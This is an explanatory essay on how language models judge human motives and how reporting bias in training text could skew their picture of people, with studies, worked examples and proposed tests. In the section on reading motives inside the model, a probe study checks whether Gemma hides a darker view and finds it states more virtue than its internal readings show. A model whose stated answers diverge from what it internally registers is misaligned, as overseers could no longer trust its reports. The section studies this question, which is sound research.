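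*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) provides the ratings for the five earlier models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares silence with reporting in the version set on the respondent's own team. From silence to reporting, people's ratings of Dr Bauer's concern for others barely changed (−0.01), while the models' ratings rose by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People's ratings of intent to harm rose by 0.66, while the models' changed little or inconsistently. Yet the models broadly matched people's ranking of Dr Bauer's moral character across the four endings, so comparing only the verdicts would have missed the difference in motives.

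The wording may account for some of the difference. The statement that Dr Bauer "wanted to help others" doesn't identify the others. A doctor who keeps quiet may want to help Dr Schmitt, and people may have thought of this more readily than the models did. Another statement is that he wanted to "make others look bad". A newspaper report will make Dr Schmitt look bad whether or not Dr Bauer wants it to, and some people may have agreed with the statement for that reason.

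### Reading a motive inside the model

A low rating for malice could mean that the model finds little malice in the story. It could also mean that the model registers some, but post-training has taught it not to say so. Wu and Shi tried to separate these explanations with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal numbers whether some property is present. They used Gemma 4 12B, an open model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, and proceeded as follows:

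1. They wrote 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differ only in the motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Tom believes in respecting rules, or worries about the dog, or hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or wants to cause trouble after an argument about noise.
2. They asked Gemma to rate the motives in each text, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it answered.
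3. For each motive, they fitted a formula that multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. They chose the weights so that texts stating the motive scored high and other texts scored low.
4. They checked the formula on events they had left out of the fitting, and made sure that an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that Dr Bauer acted on a Tuesday afternoon, hardly changed the score.
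5. They applied the formula to the original story, which gives no motive.

They then put this internal score on a common scale:

index = (score for the story − average for the opposite motive) ÷ (average for the motive − average for the opposite motive)

The averages are over the 70 events. An index of 1 means the story scores like the texts that state the motive, and 0 means it scores like those that state its opposite. Duty and intent to harm count as opposites, as do concern for others and self-interest. Wu and Shi converted Gemma's ratings in the same way, so a rating above the internal reading means the motive is stronger in Gemma's answer than in the probe's measurement.

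| Motive | Compliance office: internal | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: internal | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings and the internal readings were both low for self-interest and intent to harm, with no statistically significant difference between them. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma wasn't hiding a darker view of Dr Bauer. For duty and concern, the ratings were about 0.5 to 0.7 higher than the internal readings, so Gemma reported more virtue than the probes measured. Wu and Shi had specified these tests in advance and ran them on newly invented respondents.

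The conclusion about self-interest is less secure than the one about intent to harm. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer and Dr Schmitt were rivals for a position, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. The probe may therefore miss self-interest that a story only implies. The probe for intent to harm did better, since a sentence giving Dr Bauer a grudge raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

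Even for intent to harm, the index could miss suppression that affects all of Gemma's ratings of malice. In a preliminary check with a single invented respondent, Gemma rated intent to harm at only 2.06 out of 6 when the story said outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. If Gemma avoids high ratings for malice in general, its ratings for the 70 events will also be low, and the division in the formula will cancel the effect. The test can therefore detect only suppression specific to this story.

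Gemma's index for duty was above 1, which means it rated Dr Bauer as more dutiful than characters whose texts say that they acted from duty. This may be reasonable, because most people would feel a stronger moral obligation to report fraud than to report a dog. The explanation works less well for concern for others, where the internal reading was close to zero.

Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's activations by adding a multiple of the difference between the average activations for two opposite motives. A large enough change could bring the rating of any one motive to the human level, which shows that these differences affect Gemma's answers. But shifting the activations towards hostility also raised the ratings for self-interest and even for concern, so no single change reproduced the pattern of human ratings.

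They acknowledge that a linear probe can't capture everything a model represents about motives, that they wrote the 70 events with a language model's help, and that they looked inside only one model. They also tested Gemma's base model to learn what post-training contributes, but its average ratings for opposite motives were only about half a point apart, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 points after post-training, so the comparison was uninformative. The base model's internal readings for intent to harm were no higher than the assistant's, which is slight evidence that post-training didn't remove a darker view.

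### Motives in the model's own words

Free-text answers don't depend on how a model uses a rating scale. In another of Brotzeller and colleagues' studies, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues had given customers misleading advice, and wrote why they thought he had kept quiet or reported it. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending of the story.

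A hostile motive, such as revenge, appeared in 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of people's answers, depending on the ending, and in 0 to 1 per cent of Gemma's. Adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues raised Gemma's figure to between 55 and 93 per cent. An equally long sentence about moving an armchair left it at 0 to 7 per cent. Gemma can evidently write about malice, but seldom does so unless the story provides a reason for it.

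Gemma may have named hostile motives less often than people did partly because its answers were shorter. Wu and Shi kept only Gemma's first sentence, which named about 1.0 of the four motives on average, while people's answers named about 1.5. That could explain Gemma naming hostile motives a third less often, but people named them more than ten times as often as Gemma did.

The results for the other motives are less flattering to people than the ratings were. Gemma named self-interest in all its answers about the employee who kept quiet, while people named it in 81 per cent of theirs. For the employee who reported internally, Gemma named it in 44 per cent of answers and people in 33 per cent. Gemma's answers also seem unstable. Adding the armchair raised the share of its internal-report answers that named duty from 35 to 72 per cent, and lowered the share that named self-interest from 44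 to 6 per cent.

A single model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted all the answers by motive without knowing who had written them. Its results for the human answers correlated with the original researchers' (r = 0.91), although it identified duty as the motive more often than they had. Wu received funding from Anthropic, whose models were among those tested. According to the paper, the company had no role in the study.

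### Human raters as the reference

All these comparisons measure the gap between models and people, and neither is known to be right. Dr Bauer is fictional, so there is no fact about why he reported the fraud. The human raters may be too cynical, as people were when they overestimated how much money matters to blood donors. As with the opinion surveys, a model that is kinder than the raters could be too kind, accurate or still too harsh.

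The free-text percentages don't provide a true value either. The 16.3 per cent of people who mention a hostile motive for going to the newspaper are offering explanations for one man's act, not estimating how many whistleblowers are hostile. Agreement among ten models about Dr Bauer is still evidence about only one story. Their answers may reflect approval of reporting fraud, and could be harsher about a landlord who evicts a tenant or a politician who gives to charity.

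The choice of human sample matters too. After allowing for the different endings, the larger sample rated duty 0.34 points lower than the smaller one. Wu and Dreher can't say why, because the two samples differed in age and recruitment as well as in the version they read. The five models' ratings hardly differed between the versions.

### Experts and rational listeners

Other researchers have measured models against experts. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models how far people in short stories were responsible or to blame for a bad outcome, on a four-point scale from "no" to "high". Two psychology experts answered the same questions. The best model, Grok 4.3, gave the same answer as the experts 58 per cent of the time.

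Yu and colleagues report that score and a rank correlation, but neither shows whether a model was too harsh. A model that blamed everyone one level too much would rarely match the experts exactly but would rank people much as they did. The same is true of a model that blamed everyone one level too little. The average signed difference between the model's ratings and the experts' would show whether the model tended to blame people too much or too little. The researchers also kept only the questions on which both experts agreed, which leaves out some of the ambiguous cases where a cynical reading is easiest.

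*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) reports that models often reach the same moral verdicts as people but for different reasons, giving considerations such as harm and promise-keeping more or less weight than people do. *True (VIS) Lies* (2026) finds that models and visualisation experts differ about the intentions behind misleading charts. Reasons or intentions can differ without being darker. None of these studies reports that models generally read worse motives into people than human raters do, although Gemma did so in two cases in its free-text answers about self-interest. The absence of a general finding contrasts with the low trust some models express on attitude scales.

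A theory of how a rational listener should treat advice offers a reference that doesn't depend on human opinion. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used one in which an adviser weighs two gains:

value to the adviser = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × adviser's own gain

Here λ is the adviser's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). Suppose a salesman earns 100 pounds from a sale that leaves the buyer 50 pounds worse off. He will consider the sale worth recommending if −50λ + 100(1 − λ) is above zero, which it is for any λ below two thirds. A rational buyer who thinks the salesman is that selfish should give his recommendation little weight.

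In simple scenarios, models that answered without step-by-step reasoning followed the theory fairly closely, with correlations above 0.78. With 300 real YouTube advertisements, the correlations fell below 0.2. But a correlation can't show whether a model trusts everyone too little. The researchers also asked the models themselves how benevolent each adviser was (λ), and a model can reason correctly from an estimate that is far too cynical.

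### Testing models on real people's motives

An experiment that separates real people's motives would provide a better reference. Researchers could let participants in a paid task discover that someone has claimed too much money, and give them the chance to report it. In one version, a report would lead to a fine for the cheat, while in another it would only correct the payment. Other versions could vary whether the reporter receives a reward and whether the extra money comes from another participant. The researchers would then ask a model and human raters to predict how many people report in each version.

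Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 per cent of people report a cheat when the cheat is fined, and 36 per cent do when a report only corrects the payment. Then 90 per cent of the reporting remains when it can't hurt the cheat. If the human raters predict that 60 per cent will remain and the model predicts 95, the raters' error is −30 points and the model's is +5. The model's prediction would be more charitable than the raters' and much more accurate.

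The fine would be an imperfect measure of malice, because some people may want cheats to pay out of fairness, while others may keep quiet to spare somebody a fine. Asking participants to choose the size of the fine, at a small cost to themselves, would help identify those who want to do as much damage as they can.

Researchers could also test a model's predictions about individuals. In Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' experiment, each student made six decisions about giving books to a child. With data like these, researchers could show the model five of a student's decisions and ask it to predict the sixth. A prediction that the student won't cut her gift when the foundation gives more implies that she gives for the pleasure of giving.

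A wrong prediction might also mean that the model can't infer motives from choices. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that models came close to human accuracy at predicting players' moves in one game, but didn't improve over repeated rounds. In another game, unlike people, they failed to recognise a player's motive and apply it in a new context. A model with that weakness would misjudge both generous and selfish students, so researchers would need to check whether it mistakes generous students for selfish ones more often than the reverse.

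## What written text over-reports

A language model learns most of its view of people from text, and people don't write about everything they do. A court reporter covers the accountant who stole from a client, but nobody reports that the other accountants in the building stole nothing. If a model assumed that misconduct is as common in the world as in its training text, it could become cynical even if everything it had read was true.

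### Murders and hugs

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The paper counts phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, almost four times as often as "breathed" and nearly five times as often as "hugged". "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1.

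They give two reasons for this. Writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed of conversation in general. Writers also prefer subjects that interest people. So a writer will mention that a man has only one leg, but not that he has two.

People don't mention trivial facts in writing, even unusual ones such as a scratch on somebody's arm, so text doesn't over-report everything bad. The students who kept diaries for DePaulo and colleagues told roughly two lies a day, and hardly any of those lies would otherwise have ended up in writing. A model that relied only on written reports of particular acts might overestimate how common fraud is and underestimate how common small lies are.

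### The reporting ratio

The reporting ratio is how much more likely people are to write about a bad act than about a good or ordinary one. Suppose that one act in 100 is bad, and that somebody writes about a bad act with probability 0.1 and about an ordinary act with probability 0.001. The reporting ratio is then 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100. Out of 10,000 acts, 100 are bad and 9,900 are ordinary, so on average people will write

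- 100 × 0.1 = 10 reports of bad acts
- 9,900 × 0.001 = 9.9 reports of ordinary acts

Bad acts are 1 per cent of what people do here, but about half of what they write about.

The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning the number of bad acts for each ordinary one. If p is the share of acts that are bad, b the probability that somebody writes about a bad act and g the same probability for an ordinary act, then

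odds in text = (p × b) ÷ ((1 − p) × g) = odds in the world × reporting ratio

In the example, there is one bad act for every 99 ordinary ones, and a bad act is 100 times as likely to be reported. The ratio of reports is therefore 1/99 × 100 ≈ 1.01, or about one report of a bad act for each report of an ordinary one.

To measure a real reporting ratio, one needs a count of events as well as a count of reports. Gordon and Van Durme have both for crashes:

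| Vehicle | Crashes in the United States, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

People mentioned the average plane crash about 18,000 times as often as the average car crash. This ratio uses mentions per crash instead of the probability, because a single crash can produce thousands of articles. The figure is rough, since the text wasn't limited to American crashes or to 2006. The count of 83 plane crashes also probably leaves out most crashes of private light aircraft, but adding, say, 1,500 of those would still leave a ratio of a little under 1,000.

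The same division would work for crime, comparing the number of articles per murder with the number per shoplifting theft. The ratio can be far larger between a crime and an ordinary kindness. If people hug each other a million times for every murder, which is only a guess, the phrase counts imply that each murder gets about 4.7 million times as many mentions as each hug.

### One share, many possible rates

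Somebody who has only the reports can calculate the odds in text, but those odds are the product of two unknown numbers. Each of these combinations would make bad acts exactly half of what people write about:

| Acts that are bad (%) | Reporting ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 999 |
| 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.25 |

Reading more text of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the share of reported acts that are bad. Checking facts doesn't help either, because every report in the worked example may be accurate. A reader who concludes from them that half of all acts are bad will still put good conduct at 50 per cent when it is 99, a signed error of −49 points.

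Gordon and Van Durme suggest that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of what they write. If so, the reporting ratio should fall as bad conduct becomes more common, which makes comparisons between places less safe because the ratio doesn't cancel out. For example, officials in one town might ask for a bribe in one case out of 100, causing a scandal each time, while officials in another ask in half of all cases and nobody finds it remarkable. If the reporting ratio were 99 in the first town and 1 in the second, bribes would take up the same share of the reports in both. Heavy coverage of some kind of misconduct may be a sign that people there still find it shocking.

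Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If the odds of bad conduct in text double over 20 years, the real odds may have doubled, or writers may have become twice as interested in bad conduct.

### What readers click on and share

Websites have a reason to favour bad news if readers prefer it. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 experiments, with about 2.8 million clicks, in which the American website Upworthy showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. Because the competing headlines led to the same story, differences between stories can't explain these effects.

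One more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39 per cent to about 1.42. An effect this small could not directly produce a reporting ratio anywhere near 100, but an editor who always publishes the winning headline will turn readers' slight preference for negative words into a regular habit of using them.

At least on this one click-bait site between 2013 and 2015, readers may have been drawn more to misfortune than to wrongdoing. Words of sadness in a headline raised the click rate, words of fear lowered it, and words of anger had no clear effect. Headlines with moral language got fewer clicks.

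Sharing can add a second distortion. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, examined 95,282 articles from two American and two British newspapers. Users of Facebook and Twitter (now X) shared negative articles 1.91 times as much as comparable articles that weren't negative. The effect was stronger for articles about political opponents. If readers in the worked example shared reports of bad acts at that rate, the odds would rise from 1.01 to 1.93, and bad acts would make up about 66 per cent of what appeared on social media.

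That calculation treats every negative article as a report of bad conduct, so it overstates the effect on anyone's view of people. An article about an earthquake counts as negative, and so does one about a stranger who pulls a child out of a burning car, because of the words it uses. Earlier research on sharing was also mixed. Watson and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which a positive tone predicted sharing better than a negative one, and another study in which positive New York Times articles were more likely to reach the paper's most-emailed list.

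### The positive tilt of everyday words

Everyday vocabulary leans towards the pleasant. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Clark and colleagues took the most common words from 24 collections of text in 10 languages, including books, news, social media, film subtitles and song lyrics. They paid native speakers to rate about 100,000 words from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 50 ratings for each word. The median was above the neutral score of 5 in all 24 collections.

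Rarer words were nearly as positive as common ones. The average rating typically fell by about 0.1 for every 10,000 places down the frequency list. Garcia and colleagues disputed how independent this positive tilt is of word frequency, and Dodds and colleagues defended their analysis in *Reply to Garcia et al* (2015).

The raters saw each word by itself, so their ratings may not reflect how people use it. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* gives the example of "cause". People rate it as almost exactly neutral, but the words that most often follow it in English include "death", "problems" and "damage". Dodds and colleagues say their result doesn't mean every text will lean positive.

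Text can use more pleasant words than unpleasant ones and still hugely exaggerate how common wrongdoing is. In Gordon and Van Durme's counts, "laughed" appeared 3.9 million times and "murdered" 2.8 million, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. In life, the ratio of laughs to murders is vastly higher. Upworthy's headlines also used slightly more positive words (2.83 per cent of all words) than negative ones (2.62 per cent), although visitors were more likely to click on the negative headlines.

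The word ratings can't show that text is too cheerful either, because Dodds and colleagues didn't measure how pleasant life is.

### Slant by genre

Gordon and Van Durme expect reporting bias to vary by genre, and give the example of sports pages, which over-report matches compared with crimes. The genres that deal most with human conduct probably differ at least as much in what they over-report.

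Complaint forums over-report missing parcels because customers whose parcels arrived have no reason to write. Reviews may over-report both excellent and terrible service because they come mostly from people with strong feelings. Relatives writing an obituary seldom mention that the dead man cheated his business partner. People who write about themselves, as in job applications and company brochures, have the same reasons as survey respondents to flatter themselves, and they can also choose what to write about. They are especially likely to over-report good motives.

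Historians write more about rulers and wars than about quiet villages. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story about Cyc, a database of general knowledge entered by hand. It once contained the conclusion that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in the database born before then was. A reader of history could similarly overestimate how ambitious or violent people used to be.

Strictly speaking, fiction has no reporting ratio, because novelists don't select from a set of real events. A detective story needs a crime, and it is hard to sustain a plot in which everyone keeps their promises. But many fictional characters also make sacrifices that few real people would, so fiction may exaggerate both cruelty and devotion.

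The mixture of genres in a model's training text therefore affects how people look in it. Suppose, again, that one act in 100 is bad, and that the reporting ratio is 100 on a complaint forum and 0.1 in obituaries. Bad acts will make up about 50 per cent of the reports on the forum and 0.1 per cent of those in the obituaries. They will make up about 25 per cent of a collection with equal numbers of reports from each, and about 5 per cent of one with nine obituary reports for every forum report. A developer could change the percentage by including different websites. Collections of books vary for similar reasons. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* notes that library policies, editorial practices and the popularity of genres affect which books are in Google's scanned collection.

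### Why a model need not copy the share

A base model learns how each kind of document continues, not the average of all documents. It should predict a crime after the opening of a court report, and a low percentage in a table of victim survey results. A model that does both well has learned something about reporting as well as crime.

Statistics and surveys are text too, and they can show how common misconduct is, which ordinary reports don't. If half the reports about some kind of act describe misconduct, but an official count finds misconduct in only one act in 100, then misconduct must be about 99 times as likely to be reported as other acts of that kind. A model could, in principle, apply a similar ratio to acts that nobody has counted.

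People also reveal what they consider normal while writing about something else. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass often breaks. Gordon and Van Durme recommend such sentences as a source of knowledge that few people state outright. *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* (Gordon and Schubert, 2012) uses simple patterns in text to estimate how often people do ordinary things, such as eat a sandwich or get married.

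Remarks about conduct work in the same way. "She didn't even say thank you" reports a small rudeness but implies that people usually do say thank you. Such remarks convey what the writer expects, though, and the writer may be wrong. "For once, a politician told the truth" implies that politicians rarely do. People often overestimate one another's self-interest, as Miller and Ratner found with blood donation, so a model that learned what is normal from remarks like these could pick up the same mistake.

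### Whether models overcome reporting bias

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested the early models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They had the models complete phrases such as "The person is" and compared the score for each action or event with how often it happens in an American's lifetime, according to published statistics.

The models had learned some things that people rarely write down, and their scores for blinking and eating were more accurate than simple phrase counts. But they overestimated rare events, in some cases by more than the phrase counts did. RoBERTa exaggerated how often people are murdered or arrested, and BERT's most likely completion of "The person is" was "killed". Overall, the models' scores were further from the real frequencies than the phrase counts were. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the difference was 3.08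 for RoBERTa, 3.77 for the other two models, and 2.94 for the phrase counts.

This isn't quite evidence that the models were wrong about people. A sentence that begins "The person is" probably comes from a news story more often than from a diary, so "killed" may be a good prediction of the text. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores aren't frequencies. They also tested whether sentences about surprising outcomes, like the one about the unbroken glass, would help models choose the likelier of two events. These sentences usually made the models less accurate, apparently because the models gave too little weight to the word "not".

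Larger models did better on a simpler subject, the typical colours of objects, which people seldom mention because they are obvious. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* and concluded that very large models can overcome some types of reporting bias. Word frequency still matters, though. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), models had to judge whether one statement follows from another, and they made more mistakes when word frequency favoured the wrong answer. In *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), four open models were more likely to make colour errors when frequencies in the training text were more lopsided, but this lopsidedness predicted which answers would be wrong only slightly better than chance.

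Larger models and more data may not make up for details that people almost always leave out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that handle both images and text. People who write captions rarely say how many objects a picture shows or which is on the left, and in one very large collection only about 0.1 per cent of captions contained usable information about position. Larger models and more captions of the same kind didn't solve the problem, but captions from people who were told to include such details helped. For human conduct, the nearest equivalent might be diaries of ordinary days, in which people record the promises they kept as well as the ones they broke.

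None of these tests has a model estimate how common a kind of conduct is. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, with questions based on ten American datasets, including data on drug use, consumer spending and FBI arrests. One question is whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. In one method, the researchers compare a model's probability of answering "yes" with the share of people that age in the survey who said they had. Models performed poorly overall, and the researchers conclude that models don't naturally absorb real-world statistics from text.

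A poor score doesn't show that the models copied the slant of the news, because their errors could be too harsh on people or too kind. The arrest questions are also about the race and sex of the people arrested, not how common crime is.

Some of the errors researchers have measured are too favorable to people. GPT-4 overestimated how much money people would give away, and ten models attributed kinder motives to a whistleblower than human raters did. If a dark slant in text passed directly into a model's answers, cynical errors would be more likely. Post-training may have reversed the slant in those models, or what people write about sharing money and reporting fraud may not be especially dark.

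## Tests that separate slanted text from accurate reporting

A language model that writes something unflattering about people may simply be right. Consider three statements:

- In 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda killed hundreds of thousands of people in about 100 days.
- Nearly all American college students tell at least one lie in a week.
- Most people would kill or defraud their neighbours if they could get away with it.

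The killings in Rwanda are a documented atrocity, and the claim about students fits DePaulo and colleagues' diary study, in which 76 of 77 students reported telling a lie. The claim about neighbours is a false generalisation from facts like these. It extends what some people did during a genocide to most people anywhere, and treats small lies as a sign of readiness for fraud. A test that counts unflattering sentences would hold all three against a model, although only the claim about neighbours is false.

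Five tests could help show whether a model's dark answers come from slanted text, accurate knowledge or something else.

### Whether errors follow coverage

A model that copied its training text would multiply the true odds of a bad act by the reporting ratio. A model that corrected for some of the slant would multiply by less. Both are cases of

estimated odds = a × true odds × (reporting ratio)^k

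Here k measures how much coverage affects the estimate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the model copies the text). The other number, a, measures the model's general leaning and is above 1 if the model overestimates bad acts no matter how little people write about them. An accurate model has k = 0 and a = 1.

Suppose one person in 100 commits some act, and the reporting ratio is 100. With a = 1, the model's estimate is 50 per cent if k is 1, about 9 per cent if k is 0.5, and 1 per cent if k is 0. But an estimate of 9 per cent could also come from a model with k = 0 and a = 10, which overestimates bad acts regardless of coverage. To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to ask about many acts with different reporting ratios and see whether the errors grow with the ratio.

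Rarity complicates this test. People write most about unusual acts, and an uninformed model overestimates how common rare acts are, so its errors could grow with coverage even if coverage didn't cause them. Researchers should therefore compare acts that are about equally common but get different amounts of coverage.

### Good acts as rare as the bad ones

Including good acts in a test helps distinguish slant from ignorance and from a low opinion of people. Suppose 5 in 100 people perform each of four acts in a year. The table shows hypothetical estimates from four kinds of model.

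| Act (true rate 5%) | Accurate | Uninformed | Follows coverage | Low opinion of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, often in the news | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bad, seldom in the news | 5 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Good, often in the news | 5 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Good, seldom in the news | 5 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

A test that included only the widely reported bad act would give the same result for all three inaccurate models. The good acts show that the uninformed model isn't cynical, because it overestimates kindness as much as wrongdoing. The model that follows coverage would exaggerate heroic rescues as well as murders, and might look overly optimistic if the researchers asked mostly about rescues.

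### Questions with and without a denominator

One test is to ask a model an open question and a specific question about the same behavior. "Do nurses steal drugs from hospitals?" could open a news story, while "Of 1,000 nurses working in English hospitals in 2025, how many stole drugs from work that year?" is more like the heading of a statistical table. If a model has learned the slant of news stories but has also learned the statistics, its answer to the open question should give a darker picture than its answer to the specific one. An accurate model's two answers should agree.

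A model's answer to an open question is hard to compare with its specific estimate because the open question has no reference value. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 in 1,000 of a country's 700,000 nurses steal drugs. That is 2,100 nurses, so "many nurses steal drugs" is defensible, but a reader might take it to mean one nurse in ten. Researchers could show people the model's open answer and ask them how many nurses in 1,000 they think steal drugs. If readers infer 100 when the model's own specific estimate is 3, the open answer misleads them even though the model can produce the right figure. Researchers should also ask people who haven't seen the answer, in case readers already believed the figure was 100.

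Removing the number of people, the place and the period from the question one at a time would also help. If the estimate rises only when the question no longer mentions England, the higher figure may be a reasonable estimate for nurses elsewhere.

### One population in two languages

If Switzerland's French-language newspapers wrote far more about tax evasion than its German-language ones, researchers could ask a model in both languages what share of all Swiss adults evade tax. The question has only one true answer, so an accurate model should give the same estimate in both languages, while one whose estimates depend on the amount of news coverage should give a higher estimate in French.

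A difference between languages could have other causes. The model may be less capable in one language, or a question in French may lead it to draw on text about France. Neutral questions, such as how many Swiss adults own a bicycle, would show how much its estimates normally vary between languages.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 datasets of human answers, many from outside the English-speaking world. It puts every question to the models in English, to avoid confusing a model's picture of people with its command of a language, and suggests that later work vary the language.

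### Changing the training text

Changing a model's training text and measuring its estimates again would give the most direct evidence. Researchers could invent a profession, say harbour assessors, and train two copies of one base model on different sets of articles about it. Both sets would include an official count showing that 2 assessors in 100 take bribes. One set would also include 500 reports of bribery and 500 of ordinary work, while the other would include 50 reports of bribery and 950 of ordinary work. An accurate model should estimate 2 per cent in both cases. If the copy trained on more bribery reports gives a higher figure, the coverage must have caused the difference. Asking both copies about tax inspectors or neighbours would then show whether the effect spreads to people the articles never mentioned.

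Developers have changed models' view of people through further training, though for a different purpose. Centaur is a Llama model trained on records of what participants did in psychology experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that Centaur predicted human responses better than the original Llama model, even in experiments unlike those in its training. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model, Chiron, estimated the size of experimental effects with 82 to 94 per cent less error. Both results show that training on the right text can improve a model's predictions. But neither project varied how much the text over-reported wrongdoing, so they don't show how much that slant matters.

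Shwartz and Choi ran a partial version of the coverage test on early models, but they didn't ask for rates, and many of the events they studied, such as blinking, have nothing to do with how people treat each other. The tests with matched acts, denominators and languages are proposals that none of the studies described so far used.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Researchers have more often compared base models with their post-trained versions. Binz and colleagues did so with transcripts of hundreds of experiments, which contain about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. They looked up the probability p that a model gave to each response a participant actually made, and scored the model by the average of

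−ln(p)

where lower is better. If someone chose to cooperate and the model had given that a 60 per cent chance, it scores 0.51. If it had given 30 per cent, it scores 1.20.

Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. Both differences are small, but the one for instruction-following Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

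Hu and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. They asked 45 models how a whole group of people would answer multiple-choice questions, and scored each prediction roughly by

100 × (1 − model's distance from people's answers ÷ distance of an even spread from people's answers)

Suppose 80 per cent of people choose one of two options. Guessing an even split is 30 points off and scores zero. A model that predicts 70 per cent is 10 points off and scores 67. A perfect prediction scores 100, and anything worse than an even split scores below zero. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8.

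Post-training raised this score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, and lowered it where they were most divided. The gain disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-option question. If this holds for questions about conduct, a base model might better estimate how many people report a wallet with money in it (51 per cent did), while a post-trained model might better estimate how many commit a serious assault in a given year.

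Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training improved the score by 4.7 points on average. This seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, but the two teams used different methods. Binz and colleagues read the models' probabilities. Hu and colleagues asked post-trained models to state percentages, which worked far better. A post-trained model may therefore be able to report how divided people are even if its probabilities don't reflect it. The difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because post-trained models also did worse when Binz and colleagues checked how often a model's most likely answer was the one people gave.

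"Post-training" also covers several steps with different effects. Hu and colleagues' results for the OLMo 2 models include some of the intermediate versions:

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | After training on example answers | After training on preferred answers | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
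| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Training on example answers made all three models worse at predicting people. Training on which of two answers raters prefer then improved the two larger models but not the smallest. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant would not show the separate effects of these two stages.

### Moral and cooperative choices

None of these scores shows whether a model is too harsh on people. If 80 per cent of people would return a lost umbrella, a model that predicts 70 per cent and one that predicts 90 per cent both score 67 on Hu and colleagues' measure, but their signed errors are −10 and +10 percentage points.

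The results for moral questions have the same limitation. Binz and colleagues' data include moral dilemmas, games in which people pay into a shared pot, and a task about attributing harmful intent to others, but they report no separate results for these in the text. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a chart in the paper shows an average gap of 0.06 for economic games, the lowest of any type of experiment, and 0.18 for language tasks.

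Hu and colleagues report scores for their five best models, all post-trained. The models scored between 44 and 71 on classic dilemmas about diverting a runaway trolley. On questions about whom a self-driving car should save, all five did worse than an even spread, scoring between −57 and −11. But people's choices about whom to save are weak evidence of whether they behave well.

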